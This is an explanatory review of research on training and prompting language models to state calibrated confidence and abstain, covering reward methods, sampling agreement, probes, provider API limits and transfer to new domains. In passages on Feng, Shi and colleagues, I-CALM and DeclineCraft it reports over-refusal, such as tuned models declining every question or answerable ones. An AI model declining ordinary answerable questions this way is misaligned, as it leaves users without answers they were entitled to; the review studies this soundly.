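The next table compares the 30-billion-parameter versions. For RLCR, a program blocked every answer whose stated confidence was below the target. The shortfall is how far accuracy fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9, so a model that is always wrong has a shortfall of 0.45. The score is averaged over the questions. It adds 1 − p for each right answer and subtracts p for each wrong one.

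| | MATH-500 | AA-Omniscience | SimpleQA Verified | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall, usual reward | 0.014 | 0.265 | 0.372 | 0.045 |
| Shortfall, RLCR | 0.003 | 0.270 | 0.367 | 0.025 |
| Shortfall, RLEC | 0.003 | 0.209 | 0.368 | 0.001 |
| Score, usual reward | 0.329 | −0.198 | −0.309 | 0.195 |
| Score, RLCR | 0.360 | −0.173 | −0.311 | 0.236 |
| Score, RLEC | 0.353 | −0.015 | −0.132 | 0.261 |

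RLEC scored best over all questions, but with the 4-billion-parameter model RLCR scored 0.235 and RLEC 0.214. At equal coverage, the two methods made about the same number of errors. RLEC's main practical advantage is finer control. The model trained with RLCR stated its confidence only in tenths, so thresholds of 0.85 and 0.9 had the same effect, while changing RLEC's target by a few hundredths made a difference on competition mathematics.

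Performance on obscure facts was much weaker than the pooled shortfall of 0.001 suggests. When it had to answer, the larger model got only about 8% of the SimpleQA questions right. RLEC improved its score by making it abstain on more of them, but the answers it still gave fell almost as far short of the target as those of a model with no training in abstention. He et al. suggest that errors of this kind come from missing knowledge, so confidence is of little help. Declining every SimpleQA question would have scored 0, better than any of the three models.

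## Why does this training need model internals, and how far does prompting get?

RLEC can make a model follow a confidence target stated in the prompt, but only after training has changed the model's weights. Most users of leading models can't change the weights. They send text to a company and get text back, and what they can do about misplaced confidence depends on what else the company lets them see or change.

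| Access | Methods it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Text only | Instructions to abstain, announced rewards, asking the model for a confidence, training a separate model to grade its answers |
| Repeated samples | Agreement between answers, semantic entropy, finding questions that the model answers inconsistently |
| Token probabilities | A threshold on the answer's probability, temperature scaling, P(True) |
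| Hidden states | Probes, and steering if the user can also alter the states |
| A provider's fine-tuning service | "I don't know" examples, rewards for abstaining or for accurate confidence |
| Full weights | All of the above and any loss function, including outlier exposure, ranking penalties and a new IDK token |

The order is only approximate. A fine-tuning service, for example, changes the weights without showing the user any hidden states.

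### What each method needs

To lower a model's confidence by training, a program has to find out how each weight affects it. In the last layer of a classifier, the logit for label k is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, Σ wₖⱼhⱼ. With the uniform target of outlier exposure, the gradient for a single weight is

(pₖ − 1/K) × hⱼ.

Suppose a classifier with two labels gives an outlier a confidence of 0.9, and its last hidden state is (2, −1). The gradient for the top label's two weights is (0.9 − 0.5) × (2, −1) = (0.8, −0.4), so a training step lowers the first weight and raises the second. The training program needs the hidden state to calculate this gradient and write access to the weights to apply it. To calculate gradients for the layer below, it also needs the current weights, because the gradient for hⱼ, the j-th entry of the hidden state, is Σₖ (pₖ − 1/K)wₖⱼ.

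In principle, a program could train the model without gradients by changing one weight at a time and rerunning the model to see the effect. For a model with billions of weights, a single step would take billions of runs, and the program would still need to be able to change the weights.

Temperature scaling needs only the logits. Log-probabilities also work, because they differ from the logits by the same constant for every option, which doesn't change the softmax output. But the user needs a probability for every option, so an interface that returns only the few most probable tokens allows only an approximation.

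A user can even rescale a confidence the model has written out, usually by converting the confidence q to log-odds, ln[q/(1 − q)], dividing by a constant T and converting back. With T = 2, a stated 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a stated 0.99 becomes 0.91. This corrects general overconfidence, but it can't separate answers that the model gave the same number. This is a serious limitation for models like those studied by Ghosh and colleagues, which stated 90 or more out of 100 in most of their replies.

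A probe needs hidden states because they are its only input. Kapoor and colleagues found that a classifier that uses another model's embedding of the text can sometimes do as well, so a developer without access to hidden states may still have an alternative.

### Ways around the limits

Adding "say so if you don't know" to a prompt can also make "I don't know" much more likely, without access to the model's weights. The change lasts only while the instruction is in the prompt, and its size depends on how the model already responds to such instructions. *AbstentionOPSD* used training to make an instruction's effect permanent, and in the two larger models this raised abstention further than the instruction had.

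A fine-tuning service lets users train weights they can't see. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the user uploads questions and a grader, a program that gives each reply a numerical reward, and OpenAI's system runs the reinforcement learning. A developer could in principle write a grader that calculates the RLCR reward from the model's answer and stated confidence, and so train the model's confidence without handling gradients.

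Such a service still limits the choice of method. OpenAI lists three kinds of training job, which use example answers, preferences between answers, or a grader's rewards. These cover most methods that teach a model to say "I don't know", but offer no obvious way to add an entropy term or a new token with its own loss.

Access also matters less once training is over. A model trained with RLCR writes its confidence as ordinary text, so anyone who can read the reply can apply a threshold. If a provider did this training, every customer would benefit without access to the weights. But a probe or a threshold on token probabilities needs access every time the model answers.

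### What providers allow

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request token probabilities only with reasoning turned off. They can't turn it off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so they can't get token probabilities from those models. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that these models can return probabilities for answers given without reasoning.

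Access to token probabilities can be unreliable even with reasoning off. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted to use them as a confidence score for classification reported that both models returned them with ordinary replies. The list of probabilities came back empty when the developer required replies in a fixed data format, as many programs that use a classifier do.

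OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service, and after January 6, 2027, it will accept no new training jobs from existing customers. Customers can keep using the models they have trained until OpenAI retires the base models. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning, the kind best suited to rewarding accurate confidence, worked only with o4-mini.

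Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets developers use Claude with software written for OpenAI's models. The interface ignores requests for token probabilities and returns only one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. Claude 4.7 and later models reject temperatures below 1, but this hardly matters for sampling, since lower temperatures make the answers more alike. As of March 2026, Anthropic did not offer fine-tuning through its own service, though it invited interested customers to ask. Amazon's cloud service offered it for one older, smaller model, as AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced.

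The evidence on Google's models is thinner. In the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting token probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through its OpenAI-compatible interface, and a reply confirmed that the interface didn't support them yet. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also lists token probabilities as unsupported in its experiments with the much newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It is unclear from these sources whether Google's other interfaces return token probabilities.

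For several of the strongest closed models, then, an outside developer has to work with text and repeated samples. This is probably one reason most experiments on training confidence use open models such as Llama and Qwen.

### Asking for a confidence

The simplest prompting method is to ask the model how sure it is, which Tian et al. (2023) and Xiong et al. (2023) both studied. In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng, Shi et al. (2024) used Tian et al.'s version, in which the model first answers the question and is then prompted, "Provide the probability that your guess is correct." They chose a threshold for this probability using questions with known answers, so the method needs some labelled data but no model internals.

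With Mistral 7B, abstention scores were better calibrated when they came from stated confidence (an average calibration error of 0.26 over four tasks) than when they came from token probabilities (0.53). But when the researchers added a retrieved document to each exam question, the share of correct decisions about whether to abstain fell from 63.9% to 51.2% for stated confidence. For decisions based on agreement between answers, it rose slightly, from 64.1% to 65.2%.

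Small models in particular may have little useful confidence to report. Before RLCR training, Damani and colleagues' model stated confidences that were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so in that case the training clearly gave the user information that asking the model for its confidence had not.

### Announcing a reward for abstaining

Zong and colleagues put more into the prompt. In their method, I-CALM, they ask the model for its confidence, announce rewards and add five general principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." In the main experiment, the stated rewards are 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 points on average, so a model that maximised its points would answer when 2p − 1 exceeds 0.4, or p exceeds 0.7. The researchers don't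 actually award the points or change the model's weights.

The researchers tested three models on PopQA. After each abstention, they asked the model for its best guess to see whether the withheld answer was right. Each table cell gives coverage, then the percentage of given answers that were wrong. For the two threshold methods, they matched coverage to I-CALM's.

| Method | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
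|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% / 53.3% | 99.9% / 44.4% | 96.3% / 68.3% |
| Instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29.0% / 22.0% | 70.4% / 32.5% | 0.2% / 12.1% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56.4% / 32.3% | 70.6% / 33.0% | 44.7% / 57.1% |
| Threshold on token probabilities | unavailable | unavailable | 44.7% / 60.5% |
| I-CALM | 56.4% / 35.5% | 70.6% / 32.2% | 44.7% / 51.5% |

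The plain instruction affected the three models very differently. Gemini responded sensibly, while Llama declined almost everything. I-CALM avoided this problem, but a simple threshold on stated confidence did better on GPT-5 mini and nearly equaled I-CALM on Gemini.

Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improves the quality of abstention by 28.7% over the best method with the same coverage. They measure this quality as the share of wrong answers withheld plus the share of right answers given, minus 1. The 28.7% is the average of an 8% drop for GPT-5 mini, a 16% gain for Gemini and a 78% gain for Llama.

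Even the gain for Llama is smaller than it looks. Each method answers 447 out of 1,000 questions. I-CALM gets about 217 of those right and the threshold about 192, a worthwhile but modest difference. Among the withheld answers, about 52 would have been right under I-CALM and 108 under the threshold. Withholding fewer right answers improves I-CALM's score, but this happened partly because the model had fewer right answers to withhold. Counting its forced guesses, the model got about 27% of all questions right under I-CALM and 30% under the threshold.

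All three parts of the prompt seem to matter. Removing the request for a confidence lowered GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 25%, while removing the rewards raised it to 76% and removing the principles raised it to 68%. Each removal lowered the measure of abstention quality from 0.44 to between 0.30 and 0.38. Across five models and three sets of questions, the full prompt scored best in 14 of 15 cases, although it was compared with simpler versions of the prompt and not with a threshold.

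However, the rewards do not work by making the model calculate its best policy. The researchers told GPT-5 mini about some extreme rewards. The second column below gives the confidence above which a points-maximising model would answer.

| Points for right, wrong, "I don't know" | Best threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 0.70 | 48.1% | 90.0% |
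| 100, −1, 0.4 | 0.01 | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| 1, −100, 0.4 | 0.99 | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| 1, −1, 40 | never answer | 77.6% | 67.7% |

Telling the model that an error was 100 times worse changed almost nothing, although it should have made the model decline all but its safest answers. Announcing a reward of 40 for abstaining had a large effect, but the model still answered some questions when abstaining on all of them would have earned more. Announced rewards thus make a model more or less cautious without giving the user a reliable threshold. A developer can still find a useful setting by testing several, whereas training with RLEC made abstention respond to the stated target itself.

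### Agreement between answers

Asking a model the same question several times gives a confidence score for each answer without relying on the model to rate its own confidence. If eight of ten answers mean Paris and two mean Lyon, the score is 0.8 for Paris and 0.2 for Lyon. Semantic entropy gives one number for the whole question, whichever answer the model finally presents. It measures disagreement among the answers rather than probability, so a user has to choose a threshold or use graded questions to convert it into a confidence score.

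Repeated sampling can also estimate token probabilities that a user can't see. To estimate P(True), the user can ask the same true-or-false question 100 times and calculate the share of replies that are "true". If the real probability is 0.8, that share will typically be within about 0.04 of it. For a reasoning model, sampling may even be more informative than the token probabilities from a single run, because each sample follows its own line of reasoning.

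The main drawback is the computation that sampling requires. If the true rate of agreement is 0.7, an estimate from ten samples is typically off by about 0.14, and quartering the number of samples doubles the error. Zollo and colleagues avoid most of this computation by learning how agreement relates to a score available from a single answer, such as its token probability. To learn this relationship, they generate two answers to each of a few hundred questions and record whether the two agree.

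Suppose 200 of the questions have a token-probability score of around 0.8, and the second answer agrees with the first on 130 of them. This agreement rate suggests that a score of 0.8 should become a confidence of 0.65. Isotonic regression does this for all scores at once and ensures that a higher score never gets a lower confidence. When the system is in use, the model answers each question only once. The method doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it needs a program that can tell whether two answers agree.

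The difference between agreement and correctness limits every method of this kind. The gap between confidence and accuracy can be as large as the gap between confidence and agreement plus the gap between agreement and accuracy. Zollo and colleagues' procedure reduces only the gap between confidence and agreement. In tests on nine reasoning models and five sets of mathematics and factual questions, agreement tracked accuracy well enough for the procedure to improve calibration substantially.

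It should work less well when a model repeats the same mistake. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so a user who asked three times would have noticed a problem. A model that misses a false premise may well give the same answer every time. The questions in Zollo and colleagues' test all had right answers, so we can learn little about that case from their results.

### A second model as a stand-in

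When a closed model's token probabilities aren't available, an open model's can sometimes be used instead. Shrivastava and colleagues proposed treating them as the confidence in the closed model's answer. This can work if the same questions are hard for both models, as Kapoor and colleagues' results suggest is often the case. It should work least well on questions that only one of the models can answer.

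Zollo and colleagues built a version of their method on the same idea. Google's open model Gemma 3 4B processes the question and the closed model's answer, and a small classifier uses Gemma's hidden state to predict whether a second answer from the closed model would agree with the first. The classifier's training labels come from the closed model's answers, so this probe doesn't need that model's hidden states.

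Other models can also criticise an answer. Feng, Shi and colleagues proposed two such methods, both of which need only text. In the cooperative method, several models comment on an answer and a judge decides whether to withhold it. In the competitive method, other models write passages supporting alternative answers, and the system abstains if the original model changes its answer in response to most of the passages.

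The researchers' main measure is the accuracy of the answers given. By that measure, the competitive method reached 94.7% on MMLU exam questions with ChatGPT, against 76.6% for agreement between samples. But its other scores imply that it answered only about 34% of the questions, while the agreement method answered about 80%. When every decision to answer or abstain counted equally, the competitive method was right 60.2% of the time and the agreement method 74.3%. The competitive method would suit a user who accepts many abstentions in order to avoid errors, but the comparison does not show that it is better at detecting errors.

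### Do internals give a better signal?

Feng, Shi and colleagues also compared eleven existing methods on four tasks, using Mistral 7B, Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT. They counted a decision as correct if the system gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one. The methods they classed as calibration averaged 59.5%, training 57.6%, consistency 55.3% and prompting 47.5%.

These averages seem to favour internals, but the categories do not match the levels of access. Calibration includes asking the model for its confidence, along with token probabilities and temperature scaling. Consistency includes offering "none of the above" as an extra option, although this takes only a prompt. The prompting category is left with three rather crude yes-or-no checks: whether the model thinks its answer is true, whether it wants more information, and whether an answer it wrote without seeing the options matches one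 of them.

The picture is different when one compares individual methods. The table gives the share of correct decisions on MMLU.

| Signal | Access needed | Mistral 7B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities | 60.8% | 71.5% |
| Token probability after temperature scaling | Probabilities | 60.1% | 71.6% |
| Stated confidence | Text | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Agreement between samples | Repeated samples | 64.1% | 74.3% |

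Agreement worked best for both models, although it doesn't require access to model internals. Temperature scaling hardly changed the results, as expected, because it mostly preserves the order of the answers. The measure also makes methods that rarely abstain from easy questions look better than they are. ChatGPT scored 69.0% with stated confidence, almost exactly its accuracy when it answers every question, because it almost never abstained with that method.

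Feng, Shi and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on "I don't know" examples was one of the strongest methods on several tasks. But on a set of hard knowledge puzzles, where most of the training targets were abstentions, the tuned model declined every question.

These models are old, but a newer comparison by Zong and colleagues also doesn't show that internals are always better. On Llama 3 8B, the only model for which they had token probabilities, stated confidence was better at identifying errors. When both methods were used to accept the same share of answers, 57.1% of the answers accepted using stated confidence were wrong, compared with 60.5% using token probabilities. Token probabilities had a lower calibration error, 0.44 against 0.53, but both errors are too high for a user to take either confidence score at face value.

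Agreement between samples also did well in the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues. So a developer who can sample the model repeatedly can often get a ranking about as good as one from token probabilities. Internals matter more when the developer wants to get the score from a single answer or change what the model does.

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested altering hidden states before the model began its answer, a more direct use than reading a score from them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. On labelled examples, they looked for features that were much more active when the model correctly abstained than when it correctly answered, and for features with the opposite pattern.

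They then added the directions of the abstention features to the hidden states and subtracted those of the answering features. If v is the combined change and h a hidden state, the new state is

h + g × v,

where g is a number from 0 to 1 that grows with the activity of the abstention features for that particular input. Steering therefore has little effect on questions that do not activate those features, which limits needless abstention. All the model's weights stay the same, so this is a case where internals lower a model's readiness to answer without any training of the model itself.

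The researchers compared steering against an abstention prompt and against thresholds on token probabilities, P(True), stated confidence and semantic entropy. On UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about images, steering gave a better balance between right answers and abstentions than the thresholds. It also did well when a question didn't fit the image or the options didn't fit the question. The thresholds remained competitive when the options were sensible but didn't include the right answer.

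The text experiment used a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model and features chosen using mathematics problems. Steering helped most clearly on other mathematics problems and was less effective on MuSiQue, where the model has to combine facts from several passages. The hidden states seem to contain different signals for different reasons to abstain, so a developer with full access to the model still has to find the right signal.

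## Does the learned doubt carry over to new kinds of question?

Researchers usually train confidence or abstention on a few sets of questions, but users can ask about anything. A method can carry over to a new subject only in part. The model may still tend to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, while its overall confidence is too high or too low for the abstention threshold chosen on the old questions. Much of the disagreement in this field arises because some researchers measure how well confidence ranks the answers and others measure whether its level is right.

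### Early tests with BERT

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and one other dataset, such as questions about news articles or trivia. All the questions had answers. A developer can't know what unfamiliar questions users will ask but can usually collect some unfamiliar questions, so the researchers also used 2,000 questions from a third dataset that wasn't in the test.

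They trained a calibrator on these and some SQuAD questions. The calibrator is a set of decision trees that predicts whether BERT's answer is right. Its inputs are the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest softmax probabilities. The table gives averages over all 20 ways of choosing the two outside datasets from a group of five.

| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
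|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Softmax response, BERT also trained on the outside questions | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the outside questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the original model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The calibrator helped even without outside questions, which added only 2.4 points at 80% accuracy. All the methods were far from a perfect ranking.

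Softmax did badly because the same probability corresponded to different accuracy on different datasets. At a probability of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions. When the test contained only one of the two, the calibrator had almost no advantage over softmax. In the mixture, it probably helped largely by recognising which kind of question it had, partly from the length of the passage. Without passage length as an input, its coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%.

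Training on one dataset helped most with similar datasets. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use snippets from web pages, each helped with the other, but no dataset helped much with HotpotQA. The calibrator also failed to identify unanswerable questions. When Kamath and colleagues tested this on SQuAD 2.0, it scored 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for always giving the more common response.

Two years later, Varshney and colleagues compared several methods with the plain softmax response on 17 datasets, again using BERT. The methods included label smoothing, three kinds of calibrator and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and averages the results. None was consistently and considerably better than softmax. On familiar sentence-pair data, dropout reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by an average of only 0.28 on a scale of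 0 to 100, and the improvement on unfamiliar data was only 0.08. On adversarial data, which people designed to fool models, every method did worse than softmax.

This doesn't contradict the earlier result. Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators only on familiar data and tested each unfamiliar dataset separately, so neither training nor testing mixed the two. One of their examples shows why a calibrator may not transfer. On a set of sentences from dialogues, the classifier was right 76% of the time when it chose the label "neutral" and more than 90% of the time otherwise. Some calibrators learned to assign lower confidence to "neutral" answers, which helped on that dataset but could easily hurt on another.

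### What a model learns when it predicts its own accuracy

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because BERT chose its answers from a short passage or a fixed list of labels. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, September 2026) studied the same problem in ten open language models. Most have between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and the largest, Microsoft's phi-4, has 14 billion.

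The researchers trained each model to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, its chance of getting the question right. They used exam questions from MMLU-Pro, medical questions from MedMCQA and arithmetic problems they generated themselves. They set aside whole topics for the test. For example, a model trained on biology, law and nine other exam subjects had to judge its accuracy in history, philosophy and computer science.

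The researchers added LoRA and a linear probe to a copy of the model and trained them to predict the probability that the original model gave to the right option for each question, minimising the squared error. The trained copy could no longer answer questions, so they used it only to give the original model's answers a second score.

Before training, the models wrote their confidence as a percentage, and these percentages had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the new topics. After training, confidence was measured with a probe, and the correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean that confidence and accuracy rise together in a straight line. The change of method makes the comparison slightly unfair to the untrained models, but an untrained probe gives arbitrary numbers, so there was no better baseline.

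Yax and colleagues then examined what the trained confidence was following. They compared it with accuracy and with a measure of how concentrated the model's probabilities are, which they call output consistency:

concentration = 1 − H / ln M,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Concentration is 1 when a single option has all the probability and 0 when all options are equally likely. It doesn't depend on which option is right.

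Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, and the options are Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. The table shows four possible models.

| Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Accuracy | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

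The model in the last row almost always answers "Sydney". If its confidence depends on how concentrated its answers are, it is as confident as the model that almost always answers "Canberra". A confidence threshold can block the answers of the two models whose answers vary, but it can't block "Sydney" without also blocking "Canberra". Asking the question again doesn't help, because the answer will almost always be the same.

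This is roughly what happened on the new medical topics. For Qwen3.5 9B, trained confidence correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was high on questions that the model reliably got right and also on many that it reliably got wrong. It never fell below 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, although accuracy on many questions was close to zero. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84).

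Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the test questions were from the training questions. In arithmetic, the test topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training data included both one-digit addition and harder multiplication. In the medical and exam sets, the training and test topics were much further apart. Two other results support this explanation. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic but concentration on medical and exam questions, so the training hadn't taught them a generally better method. The researchers also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the most similar training questions. The further away a question was, the more closely confidence followed concentration rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance leaves much of the variation unexplained.

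Longer training didn't solve the problem. The models first learned to follow concentration, and later learned how accurate they were on individual training questions. On exam and medical questions, that later learning didn't carry over to the new topics, even after eight passes over the data.

The probe sat at the end of the network, where the model computes the answer probabilities, so it might have copied them. To test this, the researchers repeated the training with the probe in the middle. Confidence still followed concentration, but its close match with accuracy on arithmetic mostly disappeared, and its overall correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55.

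Yax and colleagues argue that a model has access only to what it has learned, so it may be unable to distinguish a firmly held false belief from a true one. That is plausible, but the experiment shows only that this training did not teach the model to distinguish them on distant topics, and a different kind of training might.

Concentration is still useful because a competent model that settles on one answer is usually right, which is why the correlation with accuracy was as high as 0.73. But a user who can read the probabilities of the options, or ask the question several times, can measure concentration without training the model. On distant topics, users may therefore be able to get much of the training's benefit more easily.

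The study covers only multiple-choice questions that models answered without written reasoning. The models were small, with weights compressed to 4 bits each, whereas a large reasoning model might notice an error while working through a problem. The confidence also came before the answer, so the results may not apply to scores like those of Kapoor and colleagues, which take the proposed answer into account. Because every question had a right answer, the study can't show how trained confidence behaves on questions with false premises.

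### Ranking carries over better than calibration

If confidence on new subjects mostly follows concentration, it should still rank answers fairly well but not match how often they are right. A concentration of 0.9 might correspond to 90% accuracy on a subject the model knows well and 60% on one where it has learned many popular errors.

Earlier results fit this. Damani and colleagues' RLCR model ranked its answers by confidence almost as well on unfamiliar question sets as on HotpotQA, but its confidence was much less well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) score showed a similar pattern when they moved it from trivia to arithmetic.

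Two papers tested whether confidence learned on mathematics carries over to factual questions. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trains a separate companion to judge a model's answers. After training on mathematics, the companion had an AUROC of 0.726 on factual questions, against 0.624 to 0.667 for three alternatives. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning, also improved calibration on trivia and graduate-level science questions. This suggests that the level of confidence can improve on new subjects, although *CALIBER* acknowledges that calibration there remains difficult. It treats the obscure facts in SimpleQA as a more extreme case and interprets those results separately.

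Other results are less encouraging. The method in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reads a model's confidence from its hidden states. It carried over between datasets that need similar reasoning, but gave no stable improvement when moved between factual recall, logic and mathematics. Transfer can also work in only one direction. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), training on HotpotQA improved confidence on medical case reports, but training on the medical cases did not help with HotpotQA. The paper suggests that the two tasks differ in how complex their reasoning is.

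### Is abstention a general skill?

Researchers also disagree about whether models that learn to say "I don't know" can do so on new tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe refusal as a "meta-skill" that a model can learn on some tasks and use on others. To test this, they trained models on a mixture of five datasets with R-Tuning, which teaches a model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to its answers. They then tested the models on HaluEval-QA, which was not in the mixture. The table gives average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks its answers, after ordinary fine-tuning and after R-Tuning.

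| Model | HotpotQA (in the training mixture) | HaluEval-QA (new) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 36.9 → 46.5 | 72.1 → 73.9 |
| LLaMA 7B | 41.9 → 57.6 | 76.2 → 77.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | 44.8 → 58.0 | 75.7 → 80.4 |

R-Tuning improved results by 1 to 5 points on the new dataset, HaluEval-QA, compared with 10 to 16 on HotpotQA. HaluEval-QA was also not very new, because it has the same format as HotpotQA, a passage followed by a question about it. In separate experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained on a single dataset and tested on subjects left out of training. R-Tuning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in two of the six comparisons.

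Feng, Shi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned on one dataset, replacing wrong answers with a statement that the model didn't know enough, and tested on another. They also tried transferring the training from one model to another. The share of correct decisions about whether to answer fell by as much as 33.8%. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still cited this work as evidence that abstention training generalises poorly.

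Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the data. Feng, Shi and colleagues used exam questions, puzzles that combine several facts, everyday scenes for which the model chooses an ending, and news articles in which it identifies propaganda techniques. These tasks are much less alike than HotpotQA and HaluEval-QA. They also differ in difficulty, and the method trains the model to abstain on every question it got wrong. A model trained on hard puzzles therefore gets mostly examples of declining to answer, and may keep declining on easier questions.

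The choice of metric matters as well. Suppose a model gets six of ten questions right, with confidence above 0.6 on those six and below 0.4 on the other four. If it answers only when its confidence is above 0.5, all ten of its decisions to answer or abstain are correct. On a new dataset the model again gets six right and ranks them above its errors, but all its confidences are below 0.5. Average precision is still perfect, but the model now declines every question, so only four of its ten decisions are correct. Zhang and colleagues' main score would not reveal this failure, but Feng, Shi and colleagues' would.

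The two teams also compared different things. Zhang and colleagues asked whether R-Tuning still beat ordinary fine-tuning on new questions, while Feng, Shi and colleagues asked how much worse a tuned model did on new questions than on familiar ones. A method can do well on the first comparison and badly on the second. On ParaRel's new subjects, R-Tuning's average precision with the 13-billion-parameter model was 77.3, well above the 64.1 for ordinary fine-tuning but far below its own 94.4 on familiar subjects. The new subjects were also harder, so poor transfer doesn't explain the whole drop.

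Zhang and colleagues' other version of R-Tuning, which replaces wrong answers with "I don't know", makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to answer, and these decisions transferred unevenly to new subjects. On familiar ParaRel subjects, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 45% of the questions and got 83% of those right. On new subjects it answered 41% and got only 44% of those right, so it declined hardly more often even though it was much less accurate. The 13-billion-parameter model did better, answering a smaller share of the new questions, and its accuracy on those it answered fell by 11 points rather than 39.

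### Newer tests of abstention

*You Only Pass Once* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that the choice of metric matters, because it measures ranking and decisions separately on the same data. Its method trains a probe on a frozen model to detect questions that lack necessary information. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers trained the probe on a task of finding the likelier explanation for an event, then tested it on HellaSwag, the set of everyday scenes. The abstention score still ranked the questions well, with an AUROC of 0.93. The losses in performance came from the model's answers and from the rule that used the score to decide whether to abstain.

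However, good ranking did not guarantee that training would beat prompting. A probe trained on MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several passages, scored 68.2% on HellaSwag, while the untrained model scored 70.2% with just a prompt. Transfer to HellaSwag failed with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where one probe abstained on only 8% of the questions that lacked information and another abstained on 70% of those that could be answered.

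*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that other researchers had trained to abstain, using 1,000 questions that require both retrieved documents and the model's own knowledge. Two models, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, declined much more often after that training. The 7B model correctly abstained on 89.7% of the questions that called for it, up from 57.0% before that training. But it attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions, while every model except the two Trust-Align versions attempted at least 78.7%.

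Those figures suggest that training made the 7-billion-parameter model more cautious but no better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones. After training, it declined 90% of the unanswerable questions and 57% of the answerable ones, a gap of about 32 points. Before training, the gap was at least 36 points. *DeclineCraft* concludes that such training changes how often models abstain but doesn't improve the trade-off between answering and abstaining.

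Training with rewards doesn't clearly transfer better. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models for answering questions about dates correctly and for replying "No Answer" when a question had no answer. This skill carried over only weakly to the HellaSwag, MMLU and SQuAD benchmarks.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports more optimistic results. Its 3-billion-parameter model, also trained with rewards, declined more unanswerable questions across eight domains, while its accuracy on answerable ones stayed about the same or rose slightly. The paper also cites the model's results on Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition that rarely appears in training text, as evidence that abstention transfers beyond the training domains. This evidence is weaker because a model that had merely become more cautious would also decline more questions about an obscure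 subject.

Some forms of abstention may transfer more easily than others. In *AbstentionOPSD*, training on a single arithmetic problem raised abstention on a test that also included history and science, probably because the models could often already tell when a fact was missing. The ability to recognise a likely error is harder to transfer, because it depends on what the model knows about each subject.

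Results from models without special abstention training are also evidence against a single general skill of abstaining. If there were one, the models best at abstaining on one dataset should tend to be the best on others. Kirichenko and colleagues found no consistent ranking across their 20 datasets. For example, OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on some sets of questions with false premises, but not in general.

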